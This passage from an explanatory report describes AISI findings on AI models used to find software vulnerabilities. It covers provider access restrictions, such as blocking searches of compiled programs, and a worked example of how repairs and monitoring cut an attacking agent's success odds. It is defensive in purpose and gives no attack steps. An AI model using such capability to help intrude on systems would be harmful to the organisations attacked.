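AISI advises organisations to invest in basic security now, while access to the most capable models is still restricted. Those restrictions may give defenders only a few months, judging by how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable ones. AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses and has published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

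Defenders who use the same models have some advantages. They have the source code and permission to test, and they can run an agent as many times as they like without an alarm stopping them. AISI says that defenders have reported large advances in finding flaws with recent models. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic lets anyone use the later Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but blocks it from searching compiled programs for flaws because such searches are more often part of an attack.

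Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until someone fixes it. Engineers must first sort the important flaws from the trivial ones, as AISI's had to on their own platform. A company with few engineers may fall behind on repairs even if its agents find every important flaw.

Repairs and monitoring protect a company better together than either does alone. Suppose repairs cut an agent's chance of success from 30% to 10% per attempt, and the company's security team starts to catch half of all failed attempts. In the earlier table, the attacker's chance of getting in within ten attempts falls from 97% to 65% with repairs alone, 46% with monitoring alone, and 18% with both.
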